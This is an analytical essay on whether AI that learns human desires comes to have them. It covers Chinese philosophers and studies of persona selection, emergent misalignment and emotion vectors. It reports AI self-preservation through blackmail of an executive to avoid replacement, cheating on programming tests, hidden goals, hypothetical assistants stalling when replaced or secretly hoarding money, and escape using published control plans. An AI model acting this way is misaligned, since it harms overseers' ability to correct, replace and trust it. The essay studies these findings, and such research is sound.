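### Conflict without hatred

Zhao's claim that all hostility rests on human desires and values is more plausible if hostility means ill will. The pi machine doesn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that overworked AIs will turn on people out of resentment. They expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else.

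If hostility includes fighting people for resources or control, the pi machine is a counterexample to Zhao's claim, provided someone could build it. His own call for boundless energy seems to allow for such conflict, but energy alone wouldn't be enough for a machine that could always use more matter to build computers. The rival assistants fit his claim better, because their conflict does come from human desires. But those desires are the brothers', so a designer can't remove them by leaving something out of the assistants.

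The same act can therefore have very different sources. Suppose the brother finds that his assistant has moved a large sum into a hidden account. It may need the money to buy computers for a fixed task, such as forecasting share prices. It may be hiding the money from his brother for his sake. Or it may have copied his want and be trying to get rich itself. Each explanation predicts something different:

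| Why the assistant took the money | A better program could take over its work | It has all the computers it can use | The owner no longer wants to beat his brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help with its forecasting | Hands over the money and the work | Stops collecting money | Goes on forecasting and keeps what it needs |
| To keep its owner ahead | Hands both over if that suits him | Goes on while he is behind | Stops and tells him where the money is |
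| To be rich itself | Stalls, because it would lose its fortune | Goes on while anyone is richer | Goes on |

The forecasting assistant may never have enough computers, for the same reason that the paperclip machine may never finish checking. It could then look as greedy as the assistant that wants to be rich, so offering a replacement would be the better test. Even that test works only if the assistant expects the replacement to pursue the same goal.

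Bostrom also warns about machines that behave well only because doing so is useful. The pi machine will cooperate with people as long as that is the best way to calculate pi, and its behaviour will change immediately if that stops being true. An assistant that wanted to be rich might likewise hand over a small account to avoid suspicion and keep a larger one. Its choices would be better evidence of what it wanted when it had a real chance to keep the money and no reason to think anyone was watching.

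## Whether the Chinese warnings confuse learning with acquiring

A child can learn about jealousy from a novel, learn to act jealous for a school play, or learn jealousy from an older sister. The child is jealous only in the last case. The phrase "an AI that learns human desires" can be read in the same three ways. The AI may represent the desires, which lets it predict what people will choose. It may behave as if it had them, at least where the people it learned from would have shown them. Or it may have them, so that they guide its own choices in many situations, including new ones.

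Zhao Tingyang warns of a machine that becomes people's enemy on its own account, a danger that follows directly only if the machine has human desires. A machine without them can still be dangerous, since it could use its knowledge of them to help a swindler, or act them out and do damage while the act lasts. A warning like Zhao's can go wrong in two ways. The author may mean throughout that the machine has human desires but never explain how it would come to have them, which leaves a gap in the argument. Or he may start with a machine that knows about desires and end with one that has them, without noticing that he has changed the meaning of "learn". This confusion is worse than a gap because the argument looks complete.

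### Zhao's argument, premise by premise

Zhao puts the warning very briefly in the abstract of his 2019 article. With two unstated steps added, the argument is:

1. An AI may become able to reflect on its own rules and replace them.
2. Such an AI may learn human desires, emotions and values.
3. All hostility is based on human desires and values.
4. An AI that has learned them will tend to become hostile to people.
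5. A hostile AI that can replace its own rules can remove whatever restrains it.

Zhao concludes that an AI of this kind would be the most dangerous. He asserts the first three premises, but his conclusion also needs the other two.

| If "learn" means | Can a machine do it? (premise 2) | Does it become hostile? (premise 4) | Does it remove its restraints? (premise 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| know what people want | Yes | **No** | It has no hostile reason to |
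| act as if it wanted the same | Yes, at least in familiar situations | It acts hostile where people would | **Not unless the act extends that far** |
| want the same for itself | **Possibly, but Zhao's abstract gives no route** | Quite possibly | Yes, if the restraints are in its rules |

If learning means knowing, premise 4 fails, just as studying criminals doesn't turn Russell's criminologists into criminals.

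Acting as if one had a desire is harder to assess. A customer-service program trained on angry exchanges might insult a customer, and the customer would be right to complain whatever was happening inside it. But an actor who plays Iago every evening does not plot against his neighbours. For premise 5 to hold, the machine would have to stay hostile while rewriting its own rules, which no human has ever done. If the hostile behaviour did carry over to that situation and to most other new ones, it would be a motive, whether or not the machine felt anything.

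If learning human desires means coming to have them, the argument is much better. Read strictly, Premise 3 makes human desires necessary for hostility but doesn't establish that they produce it. The argument requires only the weaker claim that some human desires often set people against each other, which the example of the envious brother makes easy to accept. This claim is also consistent with the example of the machine that calculates pi and fights for computers without any human desire. But Premise 2 then needs support, because we can't assume that a machine will want what people want. Qin complained that Zhao defined human self-consciousness without showing how an AI would gain it, and the same complaint applies to desires.

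### What Zhao's words suggest

The English abstract describes an AI "able to learn human desires, emotions and values", and Zhao seems to mean more than knowing about them. He lists "Humanization" among the article's three key words, next to "Turing machine" and "Godel", and a machine that only had accurate information about people would hardly be humanized. The article is also about a machine becoming conscious of itself. Qin says that Zhao asks what an AI would need in order to gain self-consciousness, using the verb 获得, "to gain" or "acquire". In an article on that subject, learning human desires probably means coming to have them.

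Zhao's later book supports the same reading. In Zhou's summary, the AI changes the rules to suit its own needs, and a machine that merely knew about human needs would have none of its own. The title of the collection's English edition, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2027), also seems to present the AI as a second subject alongside humanity.

The Chinese verb matters because Chinese can mark differences that the English "learn" does not. With 具有 (to possess), Zhao would be describing a machine that has human desires. With 赋予 (to endow), Zhao would be warning designers such as Zeng Yi, who want to give machines some human motives on purpose. 学会 is the closest of the three to "learn", but even it suggests more than knowing facts, because it means learning something well enough to do it, as people learn to swim.

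On this evidence, Zhao's argument has a gap, but he doesn't confuse learning what humans want with acquiring their wants. He appears to mean a machine that has human desires, and he doesn't explain in the abstract how it would get them. A passage in the Chinese article could change that verdict. If Zhao argued that an AI would become hostile because it had read and understood the record of human quarrels, he would be confusing the two. If he described a process that turns such understanding into motives, he would have filled the gap. English readers can check the third chapter of the English edition, "How Could AI Self-Consciousness Be Possible?", which has almost the same title as the article, although the word "learn" in a translation would be weaker evidence than Zhao's own verb.

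### Turning knowledge into wants

A sympathetic reader can try to fill the gap with Zhao's own claims. His AI can rewrite its rules and knows what people desire, so it could write a human desire into itself. The change might be small. In the hotel example, Harriet's robot stopped asking her permission once its commission was worth enough to it, even though its beliefs about her had not changed. A machine with a detailed model of envy would have most of what it needed to become envious.

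It would still need a reason to make the change. Russell's altruistic machine would have none, for the same reason that it wouldn't give itself ambitions, and envy wouldn't help the pi machine produce digits.

However, a machine might sometimes have a good reason to acquire a human passion. Suppose the brother's assistant is about to make a single deal with another assistant, which can cheat it out of 10. Retaliating afterwards would cost its owner another 2 and recover nothing. An assistant that counts only its owner's money will not retaliate, so the other assistant can safely cheat. But suppose that, to protect its owner's money, the first assistant rewrites itself beforehand to want revenge for its own sake, and lets the other inspect its code. If revenge would hurt the other assistant enough, cheating is no longer worthwhile, and the owner keeps his 10.

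This example is about the best case for the sympathetic reading, because it uses both the abilities that Zhao fears. The assistant has to understand revenge and be able to rewrite itself. But it also needs an earlier goal that the new desire would serve, here its owner's money. And a careful assistant would install a narrow rule to punish cheating in this one deal, rather than a whole human temperament, and delete the rule afterwards if it could. The example shows how rivalry might give a machine one nasty motive, but not that machines that understand people generally tend to become like them.

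A machine might also pick up human wants during training, before it could rewrite anything. That would supply the missing step without any decision by the machine.

### Liu Chao and the sugar bottle

The psychologist Liu Chao comes closer to the confusion. In his 2023 essay, he asks how an AI could know to refuse a request to fill a sugar bottle with arsenic and put it in the cupboard. He compares this with a request to put cockroach pills in a box labelled "poison" and store that in the cupboard. The two tasks are physically almost the same, but the first is murderous because people trust labels and somebody may be planning to exploit that trust. A list of forbidden substances would not be enough, since it would block the sensible request too. Liu concludes that an AI has to understand bad intentions as well as good ones, and that malicious people could easily use one that didn't.

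Liu is right so far. An assistant kept ignorant of poisoning would be more dangerous, because it could unknowingly help a poisoner. He also doubts that developers could keep such knowledge from a capable system, because so much of it is on the internet.

He then writes that "if it learns these values", the outcome is hard to predict. Just before this, learning meant understanding what a poisoner intends. Now he seems to mean that the AI adopts the poisoner's values, and he doesn't explain why it would. The arsenic example counts against this, because the AI that refuses understands the poisoner's intention without adopting it.

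Liu argues similarly about control. An AI that understands why someone wants the rubbish picked up will also understand why people want to keep AI in check, because people have published their plans for doing so in plain language. He compares this with religious stories in which God keeps control of humanity. Humans in those stories never find out how they were made or how the control works, whereas AI researchers have left such information open to AI. The only exception Liu can imagine is a lone hero, like one in the Chinese *Three-Body* science-fiction novels, who devises a perfect method of control and never tells anybody.

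Those plans would help a machine that already wanted to escape, but reading them would not make it want to, just as learning about hormones does not stop mothers from caring. Liu partly admits this when he says it is not hard to guess what an AI will do once it "searches for, understands, and learns" people's less admirable behaviour, unless people give it enough reasons not to. If reasons can stop it, then knowing about bad behaviour doesn't settle how it will behave, and reasons only work on a machine that already cares about something.

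That phrase is also the best evidence in Liu's favour, because it lists learning separately from understanding, as if it were a further step. The sugar-bottle passage doesn't separate the two. However, the English text is weak evidence on such a fine point, because it reads like a rough translation and calls Russell's book "AGI: A New Life". Liu also notes that the version he published in the newspaper Guangming Daily differs considerably. In the English text, he moves from knowing to adopting without distinguishing them. If a Chinese text used 理解, "understand", for the poisoner's intention and a different verb for adopting his values, it would show that Liu had not confused the two, but he would still need to explain how one leads to the other.

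### Does Russell's machine want war?

Liu also thinks Russell's aim of satisfying human preferences "obviously" includes people's preferences for war, since there has hardly been a time in history without war. Russell wants to keep powerful AI out of the hands of a few evil people, which seems to Liu to imply that AI could properly fight wars for causes that people consider righteous.

The frequency of war is poor evidence that people prefer it. Two countries might each value peace at 4, a successful surprise attack at 3, open war at 1, and being taken by surprise at 0. If one country thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its neighbour will stay peaceful, staying peaceful is worth 1.6 to it on average, and attacking is worth 1.8. So it attacks, and its neighbour may do the same, although both would have preferred peace. A machine that copied their behaviour would learn to attack, whereas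 one that inferred their preferences, as Russell intends, would look for a way to help them trust each other.

Liu's remark about righteous causes is a stronger objection. Russell is inclined to give no weight to sadism, but people who fight for a religion or for justice need not enjoy anyone's suffering. If most of a population sincerely wanted such a war, Russell's machine would have to weigh that wish against the wishes of the people who would be attacked. Liu could fairly ask Russell which side would prevail. But the machine would still be serving a preference for war without having that preference itself, so the objection doesn't support the idea that machines acquire their values from people.

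Liu is less fair when he says that everyone who treats AI as a tool assumes perfectly rational humans, since Russell plainly doesn't.

### Values settled by negotiation

Liu proposes that we stop measuring AI against human values and instead negotiate a set of values that humans and AI could both accept. He calls this the calibration of shared values. People have failed to resolve their conflicts of values alone, and with advanced weapons these conflicts could destroy everyone. Liu hopes strong AI will help, so he doesn't want to ban it. An AI that shared the agreed values could gently bring humanity together through "education and behavior modification", though he warns that the process may not always be pleasant.

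He suggests exploring, changing and creating as values, and traces all three to curiosity. He thinks curiosity may replace survival and reproduction as the main driving force once a species is intelligent enough. As evidence, he notes that people transform their surroundings far more than survival requires and sometimes destroy themselves on purpose. He also thinks these values are practical, because neither humans nor a superintelligence would ever finish exploring the universe, and because progress can be measured. Change, for instance, could be measured by how much an object's composition and structure had altered.

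Bombing a city would count as a large change by that measure. Liu could exclude such cases with a rule against harming people, but he considers human-centred aims ineffective and perhaps counterproductive.

He also has to explain why a superintelligent explorer would need people, and he tentatively offers three answers. Humans might have a consciousness that curiosity requires and AI can never have. Their emotions might supply a kind of true randomness that exploration needs. Or they might be the only ones capable of real creativity, though he doubts that this will last. The first answer undermines his plan, which relies on humans and AI sharing curiosity. If curiosity requires consciousness and AI can't be conscious, AI can't be curious.

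Negotiation is also an odd remedy for the danger Liu describes, because people negotiate with parties who already want something. If a machine only knew about human values, it would have no position to defend, and its developers could correct its goals. Even a machine with wants might accept any terms while it was weak and ignore them once it was strong. Liu's proposal assumes a machine with wants of its own, but his essay never establishes how it acquired them.

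### Xu Yingjin on preconception and bias

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, finds a different fault in today's models. In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The Philosophical Challenge That the Alignment Problem Poses to DeepSeek"), he notes that groups of people disagree about values, so there is no single pattern of human behaviour for a machine to match. In his view, an aligned AI should protect people's 前见, the preconceptions that reflect cultural variety, and filter out their 偏见, the biases that do harm. Xu argues that language models like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek can't strike the right balance between the two because they rest on behaviourist assumptions.

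Philosophical behaviourism identifies a mental state with a pattern of outward behaviour. Xu prefers functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its role in relation to the system's inputs, outputs and other states. He therefore defines a bias by how an agent handles information, regardless of the opinion's content. A bias, on this definition, is a preconception that the agent clings to despite striking counterexamples.

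Two shopkeepers might both say that customers from the next town don't pay their debts. If several such customers then pay promptly, one shopkeeper may change his mind while the other explains every payment away. Only the second man is biased, but the original sentence gives a model trained to reproduce it no information about which kind of man said it. Xu concludes that developers need a different kind of AI, made of cognitive modules that work together.

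His definition works well for beliefs, but the conclusion is too strong. Anyone who followed the shopkeepers for a few weeks would see that their behaviour differs too, and a model trained on long exchanges could learn from how people respond to counterexamples. The definition also works less well for values. No fact is a counterexample to the wish to be richer than one's brother. A person can also cling to a harmless family custom despite all evidence that it is useless, or repeat a cruel opinion that he would drop as soon as he met the people concerned.

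Xu had already criticized language models in two 2023 articles. In *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* ("'The They', 'Self-Deception' and Chat Software"), he used Martin Heidegger's idea of "the They", the anonymous public whose opinions everybody repeats, to argue that ChatGPT copies common opinion mechanically. When he tested it on characters from literature, it reproduced familiar patterns of dialogue but, in his judgement, missed the characters' inner conflicts. In *人工智能可能具有想象力吗?* ("Can AI Have Imagination?"), he added that a program without a body can't grasp the true meaning of expressions based on bodily feeling. Much more capable models have since replaced the ChatGPT of early 2023 that he described, so the literary test would need repeating, though his argument about the body doesn't depend on the version.

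These arguments make Xu almost the opposite of Zhao. The chatbot he describes acts as if it shared people's attitudes but barely understands them. So Xu does not infer wants from knowledge, and he carefully distinguishes outward behaviour from the states behind it. He would make a different confusion only if he treated a model's repetition of a prejudice as proof that the model held it. By his own definition, he would first have to test the model with striking counterexamples and see whether it still repeated the prejudice.

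### The same ambiguity elsewhere

Some Chinese warnings don't depend on the word "learn". Gan Chunsong warns of conscious robots that invent their own goals, and Jennifer Zhu Scott mostly fears the greed of the people who use the machines. Other authors leave open whether AI would learn human values or acquire them. Sun and Wang describe value alignment as using technical means to keep AI systems consistent with human values. An AI could be consistent with those values by knowing and respecting them, by conforming outwardly, or by holding them itself.

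Their remedy is less neutral. They want a balance between humans and AI as two kinds of subject, and they propose aligning the two in their identity as subjects, the basis of their cognition and their life cycles. A machine can't align its life cycle with a human one just by knowing how long people live. If it had something like a lifespan, it might well come to care how long it lasts, which is the sort of motive Zhao would keep out of AI. Whether Sun and Wang would welcome such a motive depends on what they mean by a machine's life cycle. If they mean only the stages in which developers build, update and retire a system, the worry mostly disappears.

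English is no clearer, since the same words can describe three different projects. When Russell spoke of machines learning human values, he meant that they should predict what people prefer and help them get it. Developers who reward a chatbot for answers that people rate highly also speak of aligning it with human values, though the ratings apply only to what it writes. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own. Zhao's warning hardly applies to Russell's machine. It applies to the chatbot only if training has given it wants as well as a way of responding, and to Claude if some of the human values it takes on are the kind that people fight over.

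Choosing the values carefully does not remove the ambiguity either. Liu describes three proposals for choosing them by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. Developers could align AI with widely shared moral values such as human rights, with principles chosen in the manner of John Rawls, or with the outcome of voting and negotiation. As Liu presents them, none of these proposals specifies whether the machine should know the chosen values, obey them or hold them.

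People can usually tell from context which of these a speaker means, but a machine might not. Suppose the envious brother has an assistant that can rewrite its own goals, and he tells it to "adopt human values", hoping it will be kinder to customers. If the assistant thought he meant that it should want what people want, it could consult its excellent model of him and begin by wanting to be richer than he is.

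## How imitation training blurs the distinction

Zhao's abstract does not explain how a machine that understands human wants would come to have them. Language model development suggests one route, because developers train a network to predict what people write and then use the same network to write and act. When the model makes its own choices, it may start to behave like the greedy people described in its training text, even if nobody decided to make it greedy.

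### From predicting people to acting like them

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, quotes a short story that a model completed before any post-training. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job as vice president. David has wanted the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what both characters want. So far this representation is only a preference model, and its forecast of David's conduct is like the list that Anscombe's detective keeps of a shopper's purchases.

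Developers then use the forecasts to generate text. A program adds the model's prediction of the next word to the text, then runs the model again to get the following word. This process can continue a story, or write the assistant's reply in a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. In 2021, researchers made a rudimentary assistant this way by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. If other software carries out the commands in the reply, a prediction that an assistant would write an order to sell the brother's bonds becomes an actual order to sell them.

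Before post-training, the network will continue a text as Linda, as David or as an angry stranger on a web forum. Afterwards, it responds to users as one persona, the Assistant. It can still write the others, and will usually write a villain's speech if a user asks for one.

At this stage, knowledge about a character can shape a model's own behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The model had learned a fact about another character and acted on it when it took on that character's role. Copying a want involves the same shift from knowing about someone to acting as them.

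### Thirty sellers in a hundred

Suppose the training records contain 100 sales of used cars with a hidden fault, and 30 of the sellers hide it. A model that learns to reproduce these records will hide the fault about 30 times in 100 when it acts as the seller. If the envious brother asks it to sell his car and doesn't mention a fault, it has roughly a 30 per cent chance of cheating the buyer, whatever he would have wanted.

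A system that infers preferences, as in inverse reinforcement learning, would learn from the same records that sellers want a high price and buyers want the truth. Suppose hiding the fault earns the seller an extra 1,000, which the buyer pays, and the buyer loses another 400 when the car breaks down. If the system counts only the seller's preferences, it hides the fault in all 100 sales. If it counts both people's preferences equally, it never hides the fault, because doing so causes a net loss of 400. Either way, it has no reason to match the 30 sales in which sellers hid the fault. A careful system would also infer that many of the 70 sellers who passed up the extra 1,000 wanted something besides money.

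Changing the incentives does not easily show whether a system has a want or only imitates one. A seller who lied for money will stop if paid a fixed fee whatever the price. A good imitator will stop too, because the people in its training text tend not to lie when it earns them nothing. As imitation improves, the model's behaviour follows a person's more closely when circumstances change, so imitating a want becomes harder to distinguish from having it. The difference is more likely to appear where human records offer little guidance, for example when the money would go to an account that the model controls.

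The 30 sellers who hide the fault may also be of different kinds. Suppose 20 of the 100 sellers are crooks, who always hide the fault, and 10 of the other 80 hide it out of embarrassment. Half of the crooks, and nobody else, would also forge the car's service record. At the start, an imitator has a 10 per cent chance of playing a seller who would forge it. Once the imitator has hidden the fault, the chance that it is playing a crook rises from 20 to 67 per cent, because 20 of the 30 are crooks. The chance of forgery rises from 10 to 33 per cent, although nobody has mentioned service records.

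### Whose wants they are

Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots in much this way in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They compared a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre, who keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the scene goes on, unlike an actor in a scripted play, who has studied one character in advance. This let them speak of a chatbot's beliefs, desires and ambitions, as people naturally do, without treating it as human.

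Marks and colleagues build on this account but give post-training a larger role. In their persona selection model, post-training refines the network's representation of one character, the Assistant, including its preferences and goals, and people can predict much of what an AI system will do by understanding that character. They cite cases in which Claude models wrote as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver products in person and said it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. These slips make sense if the network builds the Assistant partly from the humans described in its training data.

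A network trained to imitate text also draws on fiction about machines. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, the standard example in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had encouraged a desire for paperclips. More likely, the network produced a secret that suited an AI character. A model's statement that it has a sinister desire is therefore weak evidence that it has one.

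People disagree about whether the Assistant's wants belong to the network. On one view, the network is like a shoggoth, an alien creature behind a friendly mask. It has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation. The Assistant is a person inside the simulation, and the network itself has no goals.

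Marks and colleagues also consider intermediate views. The network might learn to switch to whichever persona keeps a particular user talking. The system would then pursue the user's attention even if none of its personas wanted it. Or there might be a second human-like persona behind the Assistant, like an actor playing Hamlet who makes him call for higher pay for actors. The network might also be writing a story in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt, though the Assistant has no such plan.

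One test by Marks and colleagues casts some doubt on the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that assigned a task to each side of a coin. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the network without post-training typically gave each side about an even chance. So the Assistant's preferences seem to affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Post-training may simply have led the network to assign a low probability to conversations about poisoning, which wouldn't require an agent behind the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter.

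For the envious brother, which part of the system wants his money matters less than how many situations the want affects. If a persona's want for money steers what the system does with his account in every market, it meets the definition of a motive, and he loses his money regardless of which part wanted it. If the want lasts only while a user is writing a story about a greedy banker, it is part of the story. The rival views do, however, predict different behavior in situations unlike the training. The Assistant's character should still be a good guide to that behavior if the operating-system view is right, but it may be no guide at all if the shoggoth view is right. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could create goals that belong to no persona, as happened in programs that learned chess from scratch, though they saw no clear sign of this during 2025.

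### Bad advice and bad character

If a model treats its own behaviour as evidence about which character it is playing, teaching it one bad habit should make it behave worse in general. Betley and colleagues reported such a result in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice and argued for enslaving humans in response to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

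Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained to give wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers without giving it any examples to imitate. In its written reasoning, one such model referred to a "bad boy" persona.

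They then looked inside GPT-4o with a tool that separates a network's activity into features, which are recurring patterns that each tend to appear with a particular kind of content. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. One of them, which they named the "toxic persona", became active when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also affected the Assistant's own answers. Adding this feature to the activity of the original GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

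*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on four models that anyone can download. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent after training on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in one well-behaved model raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62 per cent. Most of the features that had this effect involved the pursuit of power and control, including one that led a model to write "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

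That sounds more like a self-interested motive than bad advice about cars does, but it is still only an answer to a question. Wang and colleagues counted a wish for more power as misalignment only if the answer was also malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. Their results show that narrow training can change a model's general character, but not that the model wants money or rank for itself.

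Other researchers have extracted whole traits in a similar way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method, which starts from a plain-language description of a trait. Researchers collect the network's activity in two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one group's average from the other's to get a persona vector. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, subtracting it weakens it, and measuring it shows when a model is drifting.

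According to Marks and colleagues, the team that introduced persona vectors in 2025 found vectors for "evil", flattery and a tendency to make things up. The vector for evil was made up of more specific features, such as psychological manipulation and insults, which also became active on ordinary text about those things. Instructions and further training moved a model along the same vectors. A model that acts evil because a user asked it to may therefore rely on much the same machinery as one that has become evil through training. The main difference is whether the behaviour stops when the user no longer asks for it.

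### Emotions learned from stories

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined whether a model's representations of other characters' emotions also drive its own choices. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as desperation, calm and hostility, with a character in each story who felt that emotion. They calculated a vector for each emotion from the network's activity on these stories, then changed the strength of these vectors while the model was making decisions as the Assistant.

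In one experiment, researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average. On the usual chess scale, the model would then choose it about 77 per cent of the time over an activity that had previously been equally preferred. Strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303.

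In another experiment, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed a fictional company's email. It learned that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Slightly increasing the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and increasing the "calm" vector by the same amount reduced it to zero. At high strength, the "angry" vector led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company. The model thus gave up the threat it could have used to protect itself, as a furious person might.

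Desperation also made the model cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent at the vector's lowest setting to about 70 per cent at its highest. In one example, the model cheated without sounding desperate, so a reader could not have noticed anything wrong from its tone.

This is the most direct evidence that a model uses what it has learned about characters to make its own choices. But emotions are different from wants. The "desperate" vector made the model more willing to resort to blackmail, but the story had already given it something to lose. The researchers also adjusted the vectors by hand, so the results show how the vectors can affect behaviour, but not how often they do so without intervention. They stress that the results do not imply that the model feels anything.

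The study also helps explain why a model doesn't become desperate whenever a user is. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the other party's emotion. Neither set is tied permanently to the user or the Assistant. When a user was frantic, the "calm" vector was inactive during the user's message and became active as the Assistant replied. The network therefore uses the same concept of calm for everyone but tracks whose turn it is. Similarly, the difference between serving a person's want and copying it depends on whether the model attributes the want to that person or to itself.

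### What models read about AI

Most human text is about humans, but a model that identifies itself as an AI may imitate the AIs in stories. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several fairly small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus many artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that described AIs behaving either badly or well.

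The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its own successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one group of questions but not those in the other. The models chose the bad action this often:

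| What the model read | Questions the documents covered | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AIs had a large effect, and it carried over to new questions. The documents about bad AIs had a small effect that did not carry over, so they don't seem to have given the model a general bad character. A model guessing between the two answers would pick the bad one half the time, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent may partly reflect models with no settled tendency.

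The four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about bad AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily remove behaviour that a model represents clearly. However, documents about bad AIs had a lasting effect in some versions of the experiment that introduced them late in pretraining.

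Descriptions of how AIs behave can thus change what a model chooses when it plays an AI, much as the statement about Pangolin did. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic tasks, so they measured which action a model would pick, not whether it could or would carry it out. Their finding also suggests that developers can write an AI's role models themselves.

### Describing crime without committing it

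Knowing about greed and crime is not enough to make a language model greedy or criminal. All language models are trained on text about both, yet Vetter and colleagues' models gave at most one misaligned answer in 240 after training on good advice.

Vetter and colleagues also tested the connection directly. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that an AI wrote from the same material did.

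One explanation is that an answer to a user's question is evidence about the Assistant's character because the Assistant says it, whereas a story about a tyrant describes somebody else. However, an AI had also written the answers, and Vetter and colleagues can't yet say whether the format or the AI's phrasing made the difference. Wang and colleagues also had trouble causing broad misalignment with human-written text. The text had this effect only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Both findings count against the idea that training on text about bad people is enough to misalign a model.

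The purpose of an act matters too. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same code no longer makes a model broadly misaligned if the user explicitly asks for insecure code. The car sales example shows why this might be so. Suppose a buyer who is learning to spot faults asks the seller to hide one for practice. Honest sellers would agree as readily as crooks, so the chance that this seller is a crook would stay at 20 per cent after he hid the fault.

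Developers can also reverse the change. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by training the model further on 200 harmless examples. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training left most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences about the same but made it like harmful and unsafe tasks less.

A change that 200 examples can undo looks more like a role than a lasting want. Reading 200 friendly letters would not cure a person of envy. But the repair may not last. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models at first seemed to recover almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is much more brittle than earlier work implied.

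*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misbehaviour after bad training was broad but varied a good deal from question to question, and that a network's activity before that training partly predicted where the misbehaviour would appear. The character that results also depends on the training method, not only on the content of the training text. In the Qwen models examined in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training on insecure code drew on an existing harmful persona when it adjusted relatively few parameters, but moved the network away from that persona when it adjusted all of them.

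### How to catch a want becoming a motive

No published experiment described here traces a human want from a model's representation of other people to the model's own self-interested choices. Researchers could build one from methods they already use.

Researchers could take a model that predicts envious people well and find the representation it uses to do so. Strengthening this representation should make the model predict more envy from characters in a text. The researchers would then give the model real control over a client's money, with a chance to move some into its own account. If the model is honest, and removing the representation doesn't change that, then the model represents envy but envy isn't affecting its behavior there.

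The researchers would then train the model on the records of human traders who cheated their clients to get ahead of rivals, without rewarding it for enriching itself. Suppose the model now diverts money in kinds of work that the records never covered, when nobody has asked it to play a greedy character and it has no sign that anyone is watching. Suppose also that it stops diverting money when the researchers remove its representation of envy only while it makes its own choices, so that it can still predict envy in others. Together, these results would be strong evidence that a want the model had only represented had become a motive.

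The researchers would need to rule out other explanations. They should check that removing an unrelated representation of the same size does not stop the diversions. The honest and dishonest records should be equally long, given what happened in *An Emergent Mirage*. The researchers should also train a second model on the same records, with a note that the cheating is an exercise, and check that it stays honest afterwards.

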